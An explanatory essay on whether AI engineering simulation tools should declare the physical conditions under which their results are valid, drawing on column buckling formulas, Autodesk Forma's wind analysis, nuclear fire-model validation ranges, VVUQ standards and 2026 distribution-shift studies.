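# Should AI engineering tools state the physical conditions under which their results are valid?

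## What engineering AI tools compute and what makes a result valid

Engineering simulation uses computers to predict how a physical object will behave, such as how air flows round a car, how far a beam bends, or how much heat a building loses. Engineers have mostly done this by solving equations numerically, which can take hours or days for a single design. A machine learning model trained on earlier simulations or tests can return an answer in seconds, and other programs now propose designs or set up the calculations. But a trained model has learned from a limited set of shapes, materials and conditions, and it will usually return an answer even for inputs well outside that set. This raises the question of whether toolmakers should state the physical conditions under which their results hold, and build software that checks each new design against them.

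### Four kinds of tool

A solver is a program that computes a physical result by numerically solving governing equations. In computational fluid dynamics (CFD), these equations express conservation of mass and momentum in a fluid. The user supplies the geometry, the fluid's properties and the conditions at the edges of the simulated space, such as the incoming wind speed. The program divides the space into small cells and computes a velocity and a pressure for each. OpenFOAM is a common open-source example. Autodesk runs it on cloud servers to produce the "detailed" wind analysis in Forma Site Design, a program architects use to test building layouts early in the design process.

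A surrogate is a learned model that predicts what a solver or a test would give, at a small fraction of the cost. The chip maker NVIDIA describes one for car aerodynamics in *How to Run AI-Powered CAE Simulations* (CAE is computer-aided engineering). The user uploads the surface of a vehicle and an air speed, and gets back the pressure and friction on the bodywork and the velocity of the air around it. For best accuracy, NVIDIA advises speeds between 20 and 60 metres per second (72 to 216 km/h). The surface has to be watertight and correctly oriented, but NVIDIA gives no corresponding recommendation for the vehicle's length, height or body style.

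Generative design software proposes designs from given goals and constraints, using optimisation or a generative model. In Autodesk's Fusion, an engineer marks the parts of a bracket that must stay, such as bolt holes, and the space it must avoid, then enters loads, materials and manufacturing methods. The software then produces a set of candidate shapes. Each one depends on a structural calculation, so any error in that calculation affects the design.

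Language-model assistants set up or run simulations from a written request. Foam-Agent, a research system from 2025, takes a plain-English description of a flow problem, writes the OpenFOAM input files, runs the solver and revises the files if the run fails. The solver computes the final numbers, but the language model chooses the settings, and the files can run without errors even when they describe the wrong problem.

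A coloured map of wind speeds looks much the same on screen whichever program produced it, but its validity depends on conditions that the map does not show.

### A formula with conditions attached

Such conditions are far older than machine learning. In 1744 Leonhard Euler derived the load at which a slender column suddenly bows sideways, or buckles. Dividing that load by the area of the column's cross-section gives a critical stress:

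σ = π²E / λ²

Here E is the material's stiffness (Young's modulus) and λ is the column's slenderness, which is its effective length divided by a measure of how widely its cross-section spreads around its axis. A long, thin column has a high slenderness.

The derivation assumes a perfectly straight column of uniform material, with the load exactly along its axis. It also assumes that the material stays elastic, meaning that it springs back when unloaded. For steel with E = 210 GPa and a yield stress of 355 MPa, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, Euler's stress equals the yield stress when the slenderness λ is π√(210,000/355), or about 76. Below that slenderness, the elastic assumption fails because the steel yields before it can buckle elastically. At a slenderness of 40, the formula gives about 1,295 MPa, which is arithmetically correct but more than three and a half times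 the yield stress, so the column would fail long before reaching it.

Anyone competent would see that 1,295 MPa is wrong, so a plausible error is more dangerous. In 1893 John Butler Johnson published an empirical formula for stockier columns. Its curve starts at the yield stress and joins Euler's where the critical stress is half of yield, which for this steel is at a slenderness of about 108. A column with a slenderness of 80 passes the theoretical test, since 80 is above 76, and Euler's formula gives a plausible 324 MPa. Johnson's gives 258 MPa. Euler's result is therefore about a quarter too high by the empirical curve, even though the formula's own assumptions seem to permit its use.

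An engineer can find the assumptions behind Euler's formula in its derivation and work out where they fail. A surrogate model has no such derivation, so engineers have to establish its limits from a record of the data used to build it and from tests.

### Six terms to keep apart

Verification means checking that the equations are solved correctly. Validation means using measurements to check that the equations or model describe the real thing well enough for a stated use. Machine Design, an engineering magazine, makes the same distinction in its summary of the standards of ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society. Both checks matter for the column at a slenderness of 40, because 1,295 MPa would pass verification as the correct solution of Euler's equation but would fail validation.

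People use "validation" loosely. Orbital Stack, which makes a wind tool, uses "validate" in *AI-Powered Wind Simulations* in the machine-learning sense of checking a model on data held back from its training. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) allows comparison with a "referent", which can be the real system, a similar one or a more detailed simulation. Under that definition, a surrogate could count as validated without ever being compared with a measurement. For surrogates, the narrower meaning of comparison with measurements is more useful because it distinguishes agreement with a solver from agreement with the world.

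Four more terms describe ranges of conditions. Suppose a firm trains a surrogate to predict the buckling of steel columns, using solver runs at slendernesses from 50 to 200. It then loads real columns in a laboratory at slendernesses of 80, 100, 120 and 150. The predictions are within 5% of the measurements at 100, 120 and 150, which is accurate enough for preliminary sizing, but they are off by 12% at 80. In its brochure, the firm advertises the tool for "steel columns up to a slenderness of 200".

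| Term | Meaning | In this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | The conditions covered by the data a model learned from | 50 to 200 |
| Validation domain | The conditions at which someone has compared predictions with measurements | Tests at four points between 80 and 150 |
| Operating envelope | The conditions in which evidence supports the tool's error as acceptable for a stated use | 100 to 150, for preliminary sizing |
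| Declared envelope | The operating envelope as the maker states it to users | Up to 200 |

A column with a slenderness of 180 is inside the training range and the declared envelope but outside the operating envelope. If the same model is used for a final safety check that tolerates only 2% error, the operating envelope may shrink or vanish. Slenderness is also only one dimension, so an aluminium column with a slenderness of 120 is in the middle of every range in the table even though the firm has never examined such a case.

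NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, accordingly describes the validation domain as a set of discrete points that bound a region in a multidimensional space. It warns that as inputs move out of that region, the main unknown becomes whether the model's physical simplifications still hold, and that engineers do not yet have a single measure of how far is too far. NASA defines the domain more strictly, as the region where results compare favourably with the referent, which would exclude the bad result at 80. It has a separate term for the limits within which a model will produce results at all. These limits are the widest, and a model can extrapolate a long way without leaving them.

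### Two errors in one answer

When a surrogate has learned from a solver, its answer contains two errors. Write p for the surrogate's prediction, s for the solver's result and m for an accurate measurement of the same thing:

p − m = (p − s) + (s − m)

The first bracket is the gap between surrogate and solver, and the second is the gap between solver and reality. Suppose a surrogate predicts a wind speed of 5.2 metres per second at a street corner, the solver gives 5.0, and an instrument there records 6.0. The developer can report an error of 4% relative to the solver, but the prediction is 13% below the measured speed. The two gaps have opposite signs here, so a surrogate that matched the solver exactly would give a slightly worse prediction. If the gaps had the same sign, they would add up.

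Developers tend to report the first gap because it is cheap to measure. In NVIDIA's workflow the final step after training is to run the model on simulation files and look at how well it performs. Skatteboe, in a guide to the machine-learned "rapid" wind mode in Forma, illustrates its typical accuracy with two pictures side by side: the full CFD result under the heading "Target" and the rapid one under "Prediction". The solver is the target. A low test error against such a target is real evidence about the first gap, for designs that resemble the test cases, and no evidence at all about the second. (A surrogate that learns directly from physical tests is a different matter. It has no solver in between, and its test error does concern reality, within the range of those tests.)

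Closing the second gap requires measurements. Orbital Stack reports validating its CFD solver against hundreds of wind tunnel results, which is the right sort of evidence, although a wind tunnel usually holds a scale model rather than the street itself. But these comparisons tested the solver, so they support the company's AI engine only where the engine's results also stay close to those of a solver of that quality.

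### The steep site in Forma

Forma offers its users both a surrogate and a solver for wind analysis. *Forma Site Design’s rapid wind analysis offers instant insights into wind conditions* (Staahl, 2023) announced the rapid mode in June 2023 as a complement to the existing simulation, "which gives exact results for verification". "Exact" and "verification" are not quite the right words for a solver's output, but users are clearly meant to sketch with the surrogate and then check with the solver.

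That division did not work for one user in 2023. In the Autodesk forum thread *Wind detailed analysis always failed*, ThitipatP reported getting a result only in rapid mode because the detailed analysis failed every time. An Autodesk employee looked at the project and found that the terrain was too steep. The detailed mode places a virtual wind tunnel, 1,000 metres square, around the site, and the run usually fails if the ground is too steep at the tunnel's edge or the height difference across the tunnel is too large. *Technical Basics*, from the wind program WindSim, explains why such simulations are sensitive at the edge. The solver has to start from an assumed wind profile there and has no information about the land beyond, so abrupt changes at the edge distort the flow inside.

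The simulation ran after ThitipatP switched to a flat version of the terrain and reduced the analysis area, so it simulated a flat site.

The rapid mode may have returned a result partly because of the form of its input, which Autodesk documents for people who write extensions to Forma. In Autodesk's *forma-embedded-view-sdk*, a request consists of wind data, a surface roughness and two height maps, one of the bare terrain and one with the buildings added. Each map is a grid of 500 by 500 points, 1.5 metres apart. The developer rescales all heights to whole numbers from 0, for the lowest point on the site, to 255, for the highest, and includes those two heights in the request. The format accepts both cliffs and polders, but it records cliffs more coarsely. One step is 0.2 metres where heights span 50 metres, and about a metre where they span 250. The function returns a grid of comfort classes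 from 0 to 4 for the central 300 metres, with no field for a confidence level or a warning.

This doesn't show that the rapid result was wrong. It is a single report, nobody in the thread compared the map with a measurement, and the prediction may have been reasonably accurate despite the slope. But it would have been hard to check without a solver result for the actual terrain, so even the first of the two gaps was unknown. Skatteboe says the model learned from thousands of simulations but doesn't describe their terrain. If they came from a solver with the same weakness, the training data would lack steep sites for the same reason that the detailed run failed.

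A failed run is also not a reliable sign of a physical limit. AntonioCampanario (2023), in *Reopend*, complained in September that the detailed mode had been failing for a week on a site in the Netherlands, including with flat terrain. Autodesk's developers were puzzled at first, then found a problem on their side and fixed it. A hill and a software fault had produced the same outcome, and both users had to ask on a forum to find out why.

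Autodesk's current help material gives clearer guidance on when to use its rapid wind predictions than on the physical conditions under which they are valid. *Wind analysis in Forma Site Design* describes rapid results as AI predictions that are "more directional" than the simulation and best for active design work, and it recommends the detailed mode for documentation and final results. It gives no limit on slope or height difference for either mode. *Analysis in Forma* states that Autodesk has benchmarked the wind analysis against several engineering consultancies and academic benchmarks and that users need no in-depth technical expertise, but it does not specify the kinds of site covered by the benchmarking. An Autodesk product page calls the rapid predictions comparable in accuracy to full-scale analyses. That may be true for sites like those in the training data, but an architect with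 a hillside plot cannot tell from these pages whether the plot resembles those sites.

Orbital Stack, a rival to Autodesk's Forma, comes a little closer to stating when its results are valid. *Choosing Your Simulation Approach* recommends the company's AI engine for comparing building masses and its solver for smaller spaces and for details such as trees and windscreens. Users can at least look for these features in a design. Forma has similar limits, but they can be hard to find. In the forum thread *Wind analysis*, yehezkiel_wiliardyDNEE4 asked how to analyse the wind beneath canopies and bridges, and an Autodesk employee replied that the software does not support it.

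ThitipatP mentioned no warning with the rapid result. Possible warnings include that the ground was steeper than any in the training data, that there was no simulation to compare the map with, or that the software was withholding the map until there was one. Each would require Autodesk to know something different about its model. Should the tool have shown a warning, and if so, what kind?

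## How simulation software is validated for a stated range

Software can warn a user that a site is too steep only if someone has worked out the slope beyond which its results are no longer valid. Engineers in a few branches of conventional simulation have been determining and publishing such limits for years. Fire models for American nuclear power plants are an unusually clear example, because their users may have to show that a calculation stays within the model's limits.

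### A rule about limitations

Engineers at nuclear plants use fire models to predict, for example, whether a burning electrical cabinet could damage the cables that operators rely on to shut down the reactor. Since 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed existing plants to follow NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, instead of the NRC's older, prescriptive fire rules. Plants that choose to do so may use a fire model only if the responsible authority accepts it, it has been verified and validated, and analysts apply it within its limitations. The plant must meet these conditions, whereas a legal duty on AI toolmakers would fall on the maker of the model.

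The NRC worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, to document the limitations of fire models. They published a first study, NUREG-1824, in 2007. Its supplement, NRC and EPRI's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2016), compares five models with measurements from real fires. Two are collections of formulas in spreadsheets. Two others, CFAST and MAGIC, are zone models, which treat a burning room as a hot layer of gas above a cooler one. The fifth, the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS), is a CFD solver. The 2007 study used 26 experiments, and the supplement used several hundred (340 according to its preface, almost 500 according to its conclusion).

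Some of a model's limits follow from its equations. FDS assumes that gases move at less than about 0.3 times the speed of sound, so it can't model explosions, however well it performs on ordinary fires. The elastic assumption in Euler's column formula sets the same sort of limit. Other limits depend on which fires people have measured, and NRC and EPRI needed a way to compare fires to state those limits.

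### Six ratios for a fire

No plant room exactly matches a laboratory test, so a list of experiments is not much use by itself. NRC and EPRI therefore describe each experiment by a few dimensionless numbers, which are ratios in which the units cancel. The Fire Froude number is one of them:

Q* = Q / (ρ c T √(gD) D²)

Q is the fire's peak heat output, D is the diameter of its base, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. ρ, c and T are the density, specific heat and temperature of the surrounding air. The number compares the speed of the burning gases with the speed that buoyancy alone would give them. *A Way to Characterize the Range of Validity of a Fire Model* (McGrattan and Myers, 2011) gives an oil-well blowout as an example of a high value and a brush fire as a low one. Most accidental fires have a value of around 1.

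For air at 20 °C and a base one metre across, the denominator of Q* is about 1,100 kW, so a 1,000 kW fire has a Q* of about 0.9 and a 5,000 kW fire has a Q* of about 4.5. The experiments in the 2007 study covered values from 0.4 to 2.4, which includes only the smaller fire. The range in the 2016 supplement, 0.2 to 9.1, includes both.

Because Q* has no units, a small test can count as evidence about a large fire. A burner 30 cm across with an output of 49 kW also has a Q* of 0.9. Q* is still in everyday use, and the NRC's inspection manual (2024) tabulates fire diameters for selected values of it.

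Five more ratios describe the fire's surroundings. An analyst might apply them to a room 8 metres long, 6 metres wide and 4 metres high, with one open doorway 1 metre wide and 2 metres high. The fire's base is 1 metre across, a cable hangs 3 metres from the fire, and a sprinkler is 6 metres away along the ceiling.

| Ratio | Range in 2007 | Range in 2016 | 1,000 kW fire | 5,000 kW fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
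| Fire Froude number | 0.4–2.4 | 0.2–9.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Flame length ÷ ceiling height | 0.2–1.0 | 0.0–1.6 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| Oxygen the fire needs ÷ oxygen the openings supply | 0.04–0.6 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| Distance along ceiling ÷ ceiling height | 1.2–1.7 | 0.0–8.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Room length or width ÷ ceiling height | 0.6–5.7 | 0.6–8.3 | 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.5 |
| Distance to target ÷ fire diameter | 2.2–5.7 | 0.3–8.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

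A standard formula, D(3.7 Q*^0.4 − 1.02), gives a flame length of 2.5 metres for the smaller fire and 5.7 metres for the larger. The oxygen ratio is based on the flow through the doorway, which admits about a third of a kilogram of oxygen per second, enough to sustain a fire of about 4,300 kW.

The 1,000 kW fire is inside all the ranges in both editions. The 5,000 kW fire has an acceptable Froude number by the 2016 figures, but it would need more oxygen than the doorway can supply. No experiment in the supplement had a ratio of oxygen needed to oxygen supplied above 0.6. An analyst who checked only the Froude number would have missed this. Fires short of air are also harder to model because their combustion is more complicated.

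These ranges can widen without any change in the physics. In 2012, NRC and EPRI's *Nuclear Power Plant Fire Modeling Analysis Guidelines* included an example in which the flames were 1.6 times as long as the room was high. The guidelines advised against using the models for that example because the 2007 experiments only went up to a ratio of 1.0. NRC and EPRI withdrew that advice in the supplement because they now had measurements up to 1.6, and the zone models and FDS had predicted them acceptably. An operating envelope ought to grow through new measurements like these, although the example is exactly at the new limit.

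### Inside every range and still untested

McGrattan (one of the developers of FDS) and Myers caution that a fire must fall inside the ranges for a model to be called validated for it, but that this is not enough. The ratios help an analyst find the relevant experiments. The analyst must then check how well the model predicted those experiments and decide whether that is accurate enough for the job.

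The room in the table shows why the extra step is needed. If the doorway is two metres wide instead of one, the oxygen ratio for the 5,000 kW fire falls to 0.59, and the fire is within all six of the 2016 ranges. But each range was set separately, by the experiments with the lowest and highest values. The highest Froude numbers come from fires of 4,400 to 10,000 kW in a large test hall with a ceiling 7.6 metres up, where the flames were no longer than the hall was high. The longest flames relative to ceiling height come from gas fires of up to 2,000 kW in a room 2.4 metres high, with Froude numbers of at most 2.6. None of the indoor experiments in the supplement combined a Froude number of 4.5 with flames 1.43 times the height of the room, as this fire does.

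The analyst could then look for evidence elsewhere. McGrattan and Myers list the experiments that FDS's developers were using in 2011, and one series took place in an enclosure only a metre high. Its Froude numbers started at 4.9 and its flames were between 1.0 and 2.9 times the height of the enclosure, which is close to the case at hand. The analyst would want to see how FDS did on those tests, and would then have to argue that the result holds in a room four times as high, which takes some knowledge of fire that a table of ranges cannot supply.

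McGrattan and Myers conclude that developers and users have to share the work of validation. Developers cannot test every application, because models are meant to predict fires that nobody has staged. They can run a library of experiments and publish the comparisons, but only the user knows the particular room being modeled. This arrangement works tolerably well among fire protection engineers. It is less clear how it would work for a product such as Forma, which Autodesk offers to architects as needing no in-depth technical expertise. If users cannot do their share, the developer has to do more of the validation or the software has to do some of the checking.

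A range of validity is also incomplete unless it names the output, because a model can predict one output well and another poorly in the same scenario. In the supplement, FDS overestimates the temperature rise of the hot gas layer in naturally ventilated rooms by 2% on average. It overestimates smoke concentration by a factor of 2.6, and the two zone models overestimate it by factors of 3.4 and 3.7. NRC and EPRI suggest that the models may not account for smoke that settles on walls and ceilings. For the same fire in the same room, an engineer could reasonably use FDS to predict whether a cable will overheat, but could get a very poor estimate of how far an operator can see.

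### What the general standards ask for

Unlike fire protection, most fields that use simulation have no agreed set of ratios. Their standards are more general, but they too tie validation to a purpose, so no model can be validated for every use. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Evaluating the Predictive Capability of Deterministic Fire Models* (2023) gives a method for evaluating a model "for a specific use". NRC and EPRI followed an earlier edition.

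ASME publishes a family of standards on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, or VVUQ. They differ in how closely they tie the evidence to a range:

- VVUQ 1 defines the vocabulary, so that modellers can explain what evidence justifies applying a model in its "context of use".
- VVUQ 20, for fluid flow and heat transfer, has the analyst compare a computed and a measured value of a named variable at a named validation point, allowing for uncertainty in both. The resulting accuracy figure belongs to that point and draws no boundary around it.
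- VVUQ 30.1 deals with scaling in nuclear systems, meaning the differences in behaviour between a test facility and the real plant.
- VVUQ 40, for medical devices, asks for more evidence where a decision depends more heavily on the model and where a mistake would do more harm.

*NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, describes how NASA's standard came out of a team's search for agency-wide lessons after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA issued it in 2008 as NASA-STD-7009 and revised it in 2016 and 2024. The agency's software engineering handbook quotes a NASA passage noting that some models need particular attention to "defining the limits of operation". The standard also grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4. *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a glossary page by the software company Validas, says a model reaches level 4 for validation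 only if all its outputs compare favourably with data from the real system across its full operating range. The 5,000 kW fire suggests that models could rarely pass this test. NASA (2026) has since added an appendix on use statements to the handbook that accompanies the standard.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, a structured way for experts to grade the evidence behind a simulation. NAFEMS reports that engineering programmes use it to record how far a prediction lies from the validation data, how the analysts treated each source of uncertainty, and what risk remains for managers to accept. The programmes rely on expert judgement because they have no single measure of how far is too far, and experts can record a distance without agreeing on how to measure it. Fire engineers have partly solved this problem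 with their six ratios, but they have no rule for how much less accurate a prediction becomes at a Froude number of 10 or 12.

### Credible or reliable

Barna Szabó, whose company develops finite element software, thinks the ASME and NASA standards focus on the wrong property. He reads them as being about credibility, which depends on process, meaning whether the modellers carried out and documented the appropriate activities. In his view, a decision-maker needs reliability, which depends on whether the predicted quantity is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. One of his examples is a spacecraft project that needs to know every margin of safety to within 3%. The team could follow the standards fully and still not know whether its margins are that accurate. NASA's scores don't help, because they rank the maturity of a process, and moving from level 2 to level 3 doesn't correspond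 to any particular size of error.

Lingegowda, Mahalanabish and colleagues (2026) describe a framework from Bosch, the German engineering company, that offers a standardised procedure for assessing simulations. It aims to make their results traceable, risk-aware and technically credible. Traceability is useful, but it does not guarantee that a result is correct.

Still, Szabó draws the line between process and outcome too sharply. An analyst who follows VVUQ 20 gets a measured discrepancy in a named variable, which is information about an outcome. VVUQ 40 bases the amount of evidence required on the decision. The NRC and EPRI supplement contains the kind of error figures he is asking for. For each model and output, it gives a bias factor, roughly the average ratio of prediction to measurement, and a relative standard deviation, which describes the scatter around that average.

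Suppose that FDS and the zone model CFAST both predict that the gas under the ceiling of a naturally ventilated room will heat up by 300 °C, and that a piece of equipment there fails if the rise exceeds 350 °C. FDS has a bias factor of 1.02 and a scatter of 7% for this output. Dividing 300 by 1.02 gives a best estimate of 294 °C, with a standard deviation of about 21 °C. CFAST has a bias factor of 1.21 and a scatter of 38%, so its best estimate is 248 °C, with a standard deviation of about 94 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the equipment fails is about 0.3% based on the FDS result and 14% based on the CFAST result. The chance is higher with CFAST, even though it overpredicts the temperature rise on average, because its scatter is much larger.

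A manager can use those percentages with some caution, because not all of the errors in the supplement are normally distributed. The analyst also still has to add the uncertainty in the inputs, especially in the size of the fire.

The error figures also come from particular experiments, so they apply only to fires similar to those tested. Szabó likewise holds that a prediction is reliable only if the model is properly formulated and its inputs and fitted parameters lie within what he calls the domain of calibration. The model's assumptions and the limits of the experimental data define this domain. So he needs a stated range as much as the standards bodies do. His objection adds that the range should come with an error figure for each output and an argument that the error is small enough for the intended use. These two additions turn a validation domain into an operating envelope.

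### What carries over to learned models

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts this tradition to models that learn physical behaviour from data. One of its 16 recommendations is directly about range. Developers should specify the conditions for verification, calibration (fitting the model to observations of a particular system), validation and final application. These conditions include the geometry, the timescale, what happens at the boundaries and what drives the system from outside. Developers should also address any differences between these conditions and those in the training data.

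Their running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The modellers might calibrate it on the speed of the ice surface, validate it on changes over the past decade in where the ice begins to float, and then use it to predict the glacier's mass in 2100, for which no measurements can exist yet. Listing the four sets of conditions side by side, in a model card or elsewhere, makes that gap hard to overlook, though it doesn't remove it.

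Two practices from fire modelling apply almost unchanged to surrogates. NRC and EPRI tie their error figures to particular versions of each program, and FDS's developers rerun the validation cases with every minor release. Retraining a surrogate should count as a new release even if the code hasn't changed. Jakeman and colleagues note that training results can depend on the random seed and starting values, and recommend reporting how much the error varies with them.

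The other habit is keeping a record of the data, including what is missing. When a simulation crashes, the developer has to either leave it out or fill in the missing data, and Jakeman and colleagues want that choice documented. For Forma, such a record would show whether the training data lack steep sites.

Verification is harder to transfer to neural networks. Programmers can check a solver by refining its grid and watching the error shrink. Theory predicts the rate for many methods (halving the cell size should often cut the error to about a quarter), and a slower rate points to a bug or to a feature of the flow that the grid does not resolve. No such rate is known for neural networks in general. More data or a larger network may bring little improvement, because training can settle on a mediocre solution. Developers usually just test the trained model on held-back data. Jakeman and colleagues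 consider this insufficient because it doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a different model size.

Extrapolation is also harder for a surrogate than for a solver such as FDS. Away from its validation experiments, FDS still solves equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. These equations don't guarantee a good answer, but they constrain it, which is part of the reason a few hundred experiments can support claims about a wide range of fires. An ordinary surrogate has no such constraint unless its developers build one in. Jakeman and colleagues see some progress for hybrid models, in which a learned component sits inside trusted physical equations, but they think that estimating extrapolation error in purely learned models still needs significant research. The same number of validation tests should therefore support a narrower declared envelope for a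 surrogate than for a solver.

ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, has not yet produced a standard to fill this gap. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, describes how the subcommittee has shifted its priorities towards a framework for judging whether a learned model is credible. It faces some basic questions, including whether one framework can be broad enough for every field and still be useful for a particular model, and whether learned models need their own framework at all, given that engineers have fitted formulas to data for more than a century.

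Kaizer proposes treating a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which the modeller knows more than the data alone reveal. His framework starts from a set of axioms that must hold for any credible model, and an assessor asks whether each can reasonably be shown to be true. The idea is attractive because it would put solvers and surrogates under the same test and make the surrogate's missing knowledge explicit. But ASME's catalogue of March 2026 lists no VVUQ 70 document. ASME (2026) scheduled a three-hour meeting of the VVUQ 70 subcommittee for that May, at a symposium where researchers also spoke about certifying machine learning and using language models to check simulations against NASA's standards. For now, a toolmaker who wants to follow an ASME standard for surrogates has to adapt one written for other models.

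### Shapes have no short list

The largest difficulty, which fire modellers mostly avoid, is choosing a few numbers that capture the conditions that matter, including shape. Their six ratios work because decades of research have identified what matters most in a room fire, and because they describe the room only by its height, length, width and openings. The ratios still miss part of the shape, since a room with a sloping ceiling can have the same six values as a room with a flat one. NRC and EPRI treat such cases as exceptions. They tested only FDS on sloping ceilings, because the other models cannot represent them, and its predictions of when sprinklers would go off appeared less certain there. When they assessed the simple formulas for gas temperature, they left out experiments with irregular rooms, several storeys or vents in the ceiling.

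Makers of AI engineering tools could easily copy plain exclusions like these. For example, the maker of a wind tool can state that the tool does not cover canopies, and a user can see whether a design has one.

Dimensionless numbers are also still useful for inputs other than shape. NVIDIA recommends air speeds of 20 to 60 metres per second for its car surrogate. Aerodynamicists usually combine speed with size in the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (about 0.000015 m²/s). For a car 4.5 metres long, NVIDIA's speeds correspond to Reynolds numbers between 6 and 18 million. A coach 12 metres long at 30 metres per second is within the recommended speeds, but its Reynolds number is 24 million, above that range.

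The coach's shape is probably a bigger problem than its Reynolds number, and no comparable number exists for shape. Two cars can have the same length, width, height and Reynolds number, but if one has a sloping rear and the other an upright one, the air will leave them differently. A developer can add measurements, such as the angle of the rear window or the radius of a corner, but each addition creates more combinations to test. Dividing each of six ratios into low, middle and high gives 729 combinations, which is more than the number of fires in the NRC and EPRI supplement. Doing the same with twenty measurements gives about 3.5 billion. The two height maps in a request to Forma's rapid wind mode contain half a million heights in total, and wind engineers have no accepted small set of ratios that an architect could use to check whether the site resembles those in the training data.

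## How prediction error grows with new shapes, materials and climates

Even without a few numbers that describe shape, a toolmaker can test a model on designs unlike those in its training data and measure how much accuracy it loses. Researchers call a difference between training inputs and the inputs in use a distribution shift, and they call the inputs that differ out of distribution. In several studies from 2026, the loss ranges from none to a 35-fold increase in error.

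### When the flow separates

Aircraft wings show how abruptly a model can become inaccurate. Engineers express lift as a coefficient, which adjusts the force for the size of the wing and the speed and density of the air. In theory, the lift coefficient of a thin aerofoil (the cross-section of a wing) at a small angle to the airflow rises by 2π per radian, or about 0.11 per degree. A symmetrical aerofoil should therefore have a lift coefficient of about 0.55 at 5 degrees and 1.1 at 10 degrees, and measurements closely match these predictions.

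A surrogate trained on angles of attack up to 10 degrees would fit a straight line between angle and lift, and extending that line to 18 degrees would give a lift coefficient of about 2.0. But at steep angles the air separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls. In wind tunnel tests of the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical test aerofoil, the coefficient typically peaks at about 1.5 or 1.6 near 16 degrees and then drops sharply, though the exact figures depend on the Reynolds number and surface roughness. A prediction of 2.0 is a quarter to a third above the aerofoil's maximum lift, and further above its lift at 18 degrees.

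The surrogate could have almost no error on its held-back test cases, because they also come from angles up to 10 degrees. Ten times as many simulations at those angles wouldn't help, since nothing in them distinguishes an aerofoil that stalls at 16 degrees from one that never stalls. An engineer can calculate where Euler's column formula fails, but the surrogate's limit has to be found by testing beyond 10 degrees. This can be done with a solver, but a wind tunnel is preferable because many solvers are unreliable near stall.

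New conditions don't always increase the error so sharply. Chen, Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Learnable Composition for Neural Operators*, simulated the flow around 256 pitching aerofoils, which rock nose-up and nose-down. They trained models on the slowest 70% and tested them on the fastest 30%. After 20 predicted time steps, the error in the flow field was only 5% to 14% higher for the faster aerofoils, depending on the model. The number of steps mattered far more, since the best model's error grew about twentyfold between the first step and the twentieth, even at the slower speeds. A developer who stated only the range of pitching speeds would therefore leave out the more important condition, the number of time steps predicted.

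The models' errors in lift and drag were roughly 3 to 10 times the size of the true forces, at both slow and fast speeds. Chen and colleagues point out that small true values inflate this ratio, but the models clearly predicted the flow much better than the forces on the aerofoil.

### Shapes and manufacturing processes

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on four industrial tasks: hot rolling of metal slabs, sheet metal forming, stress in an electric motor's rotor, and cooling of electronics by a finned heatsink. For each task, domain experts chose the most influential input, such as a dimension or a process setting. The researchers then trained models on one part of that input's range and tested them on another. The number of simulations per task, training and testing combined, ranged from 512 (heatsinks) to 5,000 (rolling).

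The table shows the errors of two neural networks, Transolver and PointNet, at the middle of three difficulty levels. Each error is an average over all the predicted quantities, scaled so that quantities in different units can be combined.

| Task | Transolver, inside the range | Transolver, outside | PointNet, inside the range | PointNet, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.027 | 0.940 | 0.035 | 0.305 |
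| Sheet metal forming | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.104 | 0.152 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.188 | 0.266 |
| Heatsink | 0.225 | 0.560 | 0.428 | 0.490 |

Transolver generalised very well to new motors and formed sheets, but its error rose 35-fold in hot rolling. It was more accurate than PointNet inside the training range on all four tasks, but PointNet was more accurate outside that range on two of them. A buyer who compared only the usual test errors would choose Transolver for hot rolling and get about three times PointNet's error on slabs outside the training range.

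The measured size of the shift is at best a rough guide to where these losses occur, and a poor guide to how large they are. Setinek and colleagues measured it with the proxy A-distance, which is near 0 when a classifier cannot tell the two groups of solver results apart and near 2 when it always can. Transolver lost the least accuracy on the two tasks with the smallest distances, motors (0.31) and formed sheets (0.93). But rolling and heatsinks had almost the same distance (1.765 and 1.767), and Transolver's error rose 35-fold in one and only 2.5-fold in the other. PointNet's error rose by only 14% on heatsinks, less than on motors or formed sheets. Calculating the distance also requires solver results from the new range, which a user with a new design does not have.

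How much the error grows also depends on the output. For a third network, GraphSAGE, the overall error in hot rolling rose about tenfold. Its error in the slab's deformation rose from 0.65 to 4.6 millimetres, and its error in temperature from 0.6 to 3.9 °C. Engineers particularly care about plastic strain (permanent deformation) along the slab's centre line, where the error rose much less, from about 7% to 12%. A check on whether the predicted stresses were consistent with one another did not reveal the larger errors, since its average score was 0.051 both inside and outside the range.

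Setinek and colleagues also tried to reduce the error on new inputs by including those inputs in training, without the solver's answers. This lowered the average error on the new inputs for every task, but it sometimes made an important output less accurate. For sheet metal, Transolver's average error fell from 0.072 to 0.055, while its error in the stress across the sheet rose from about 3% to 13%. A developer who adapted a model this way could truthfully report a lower average error even if the output a user needed had become less accurate.

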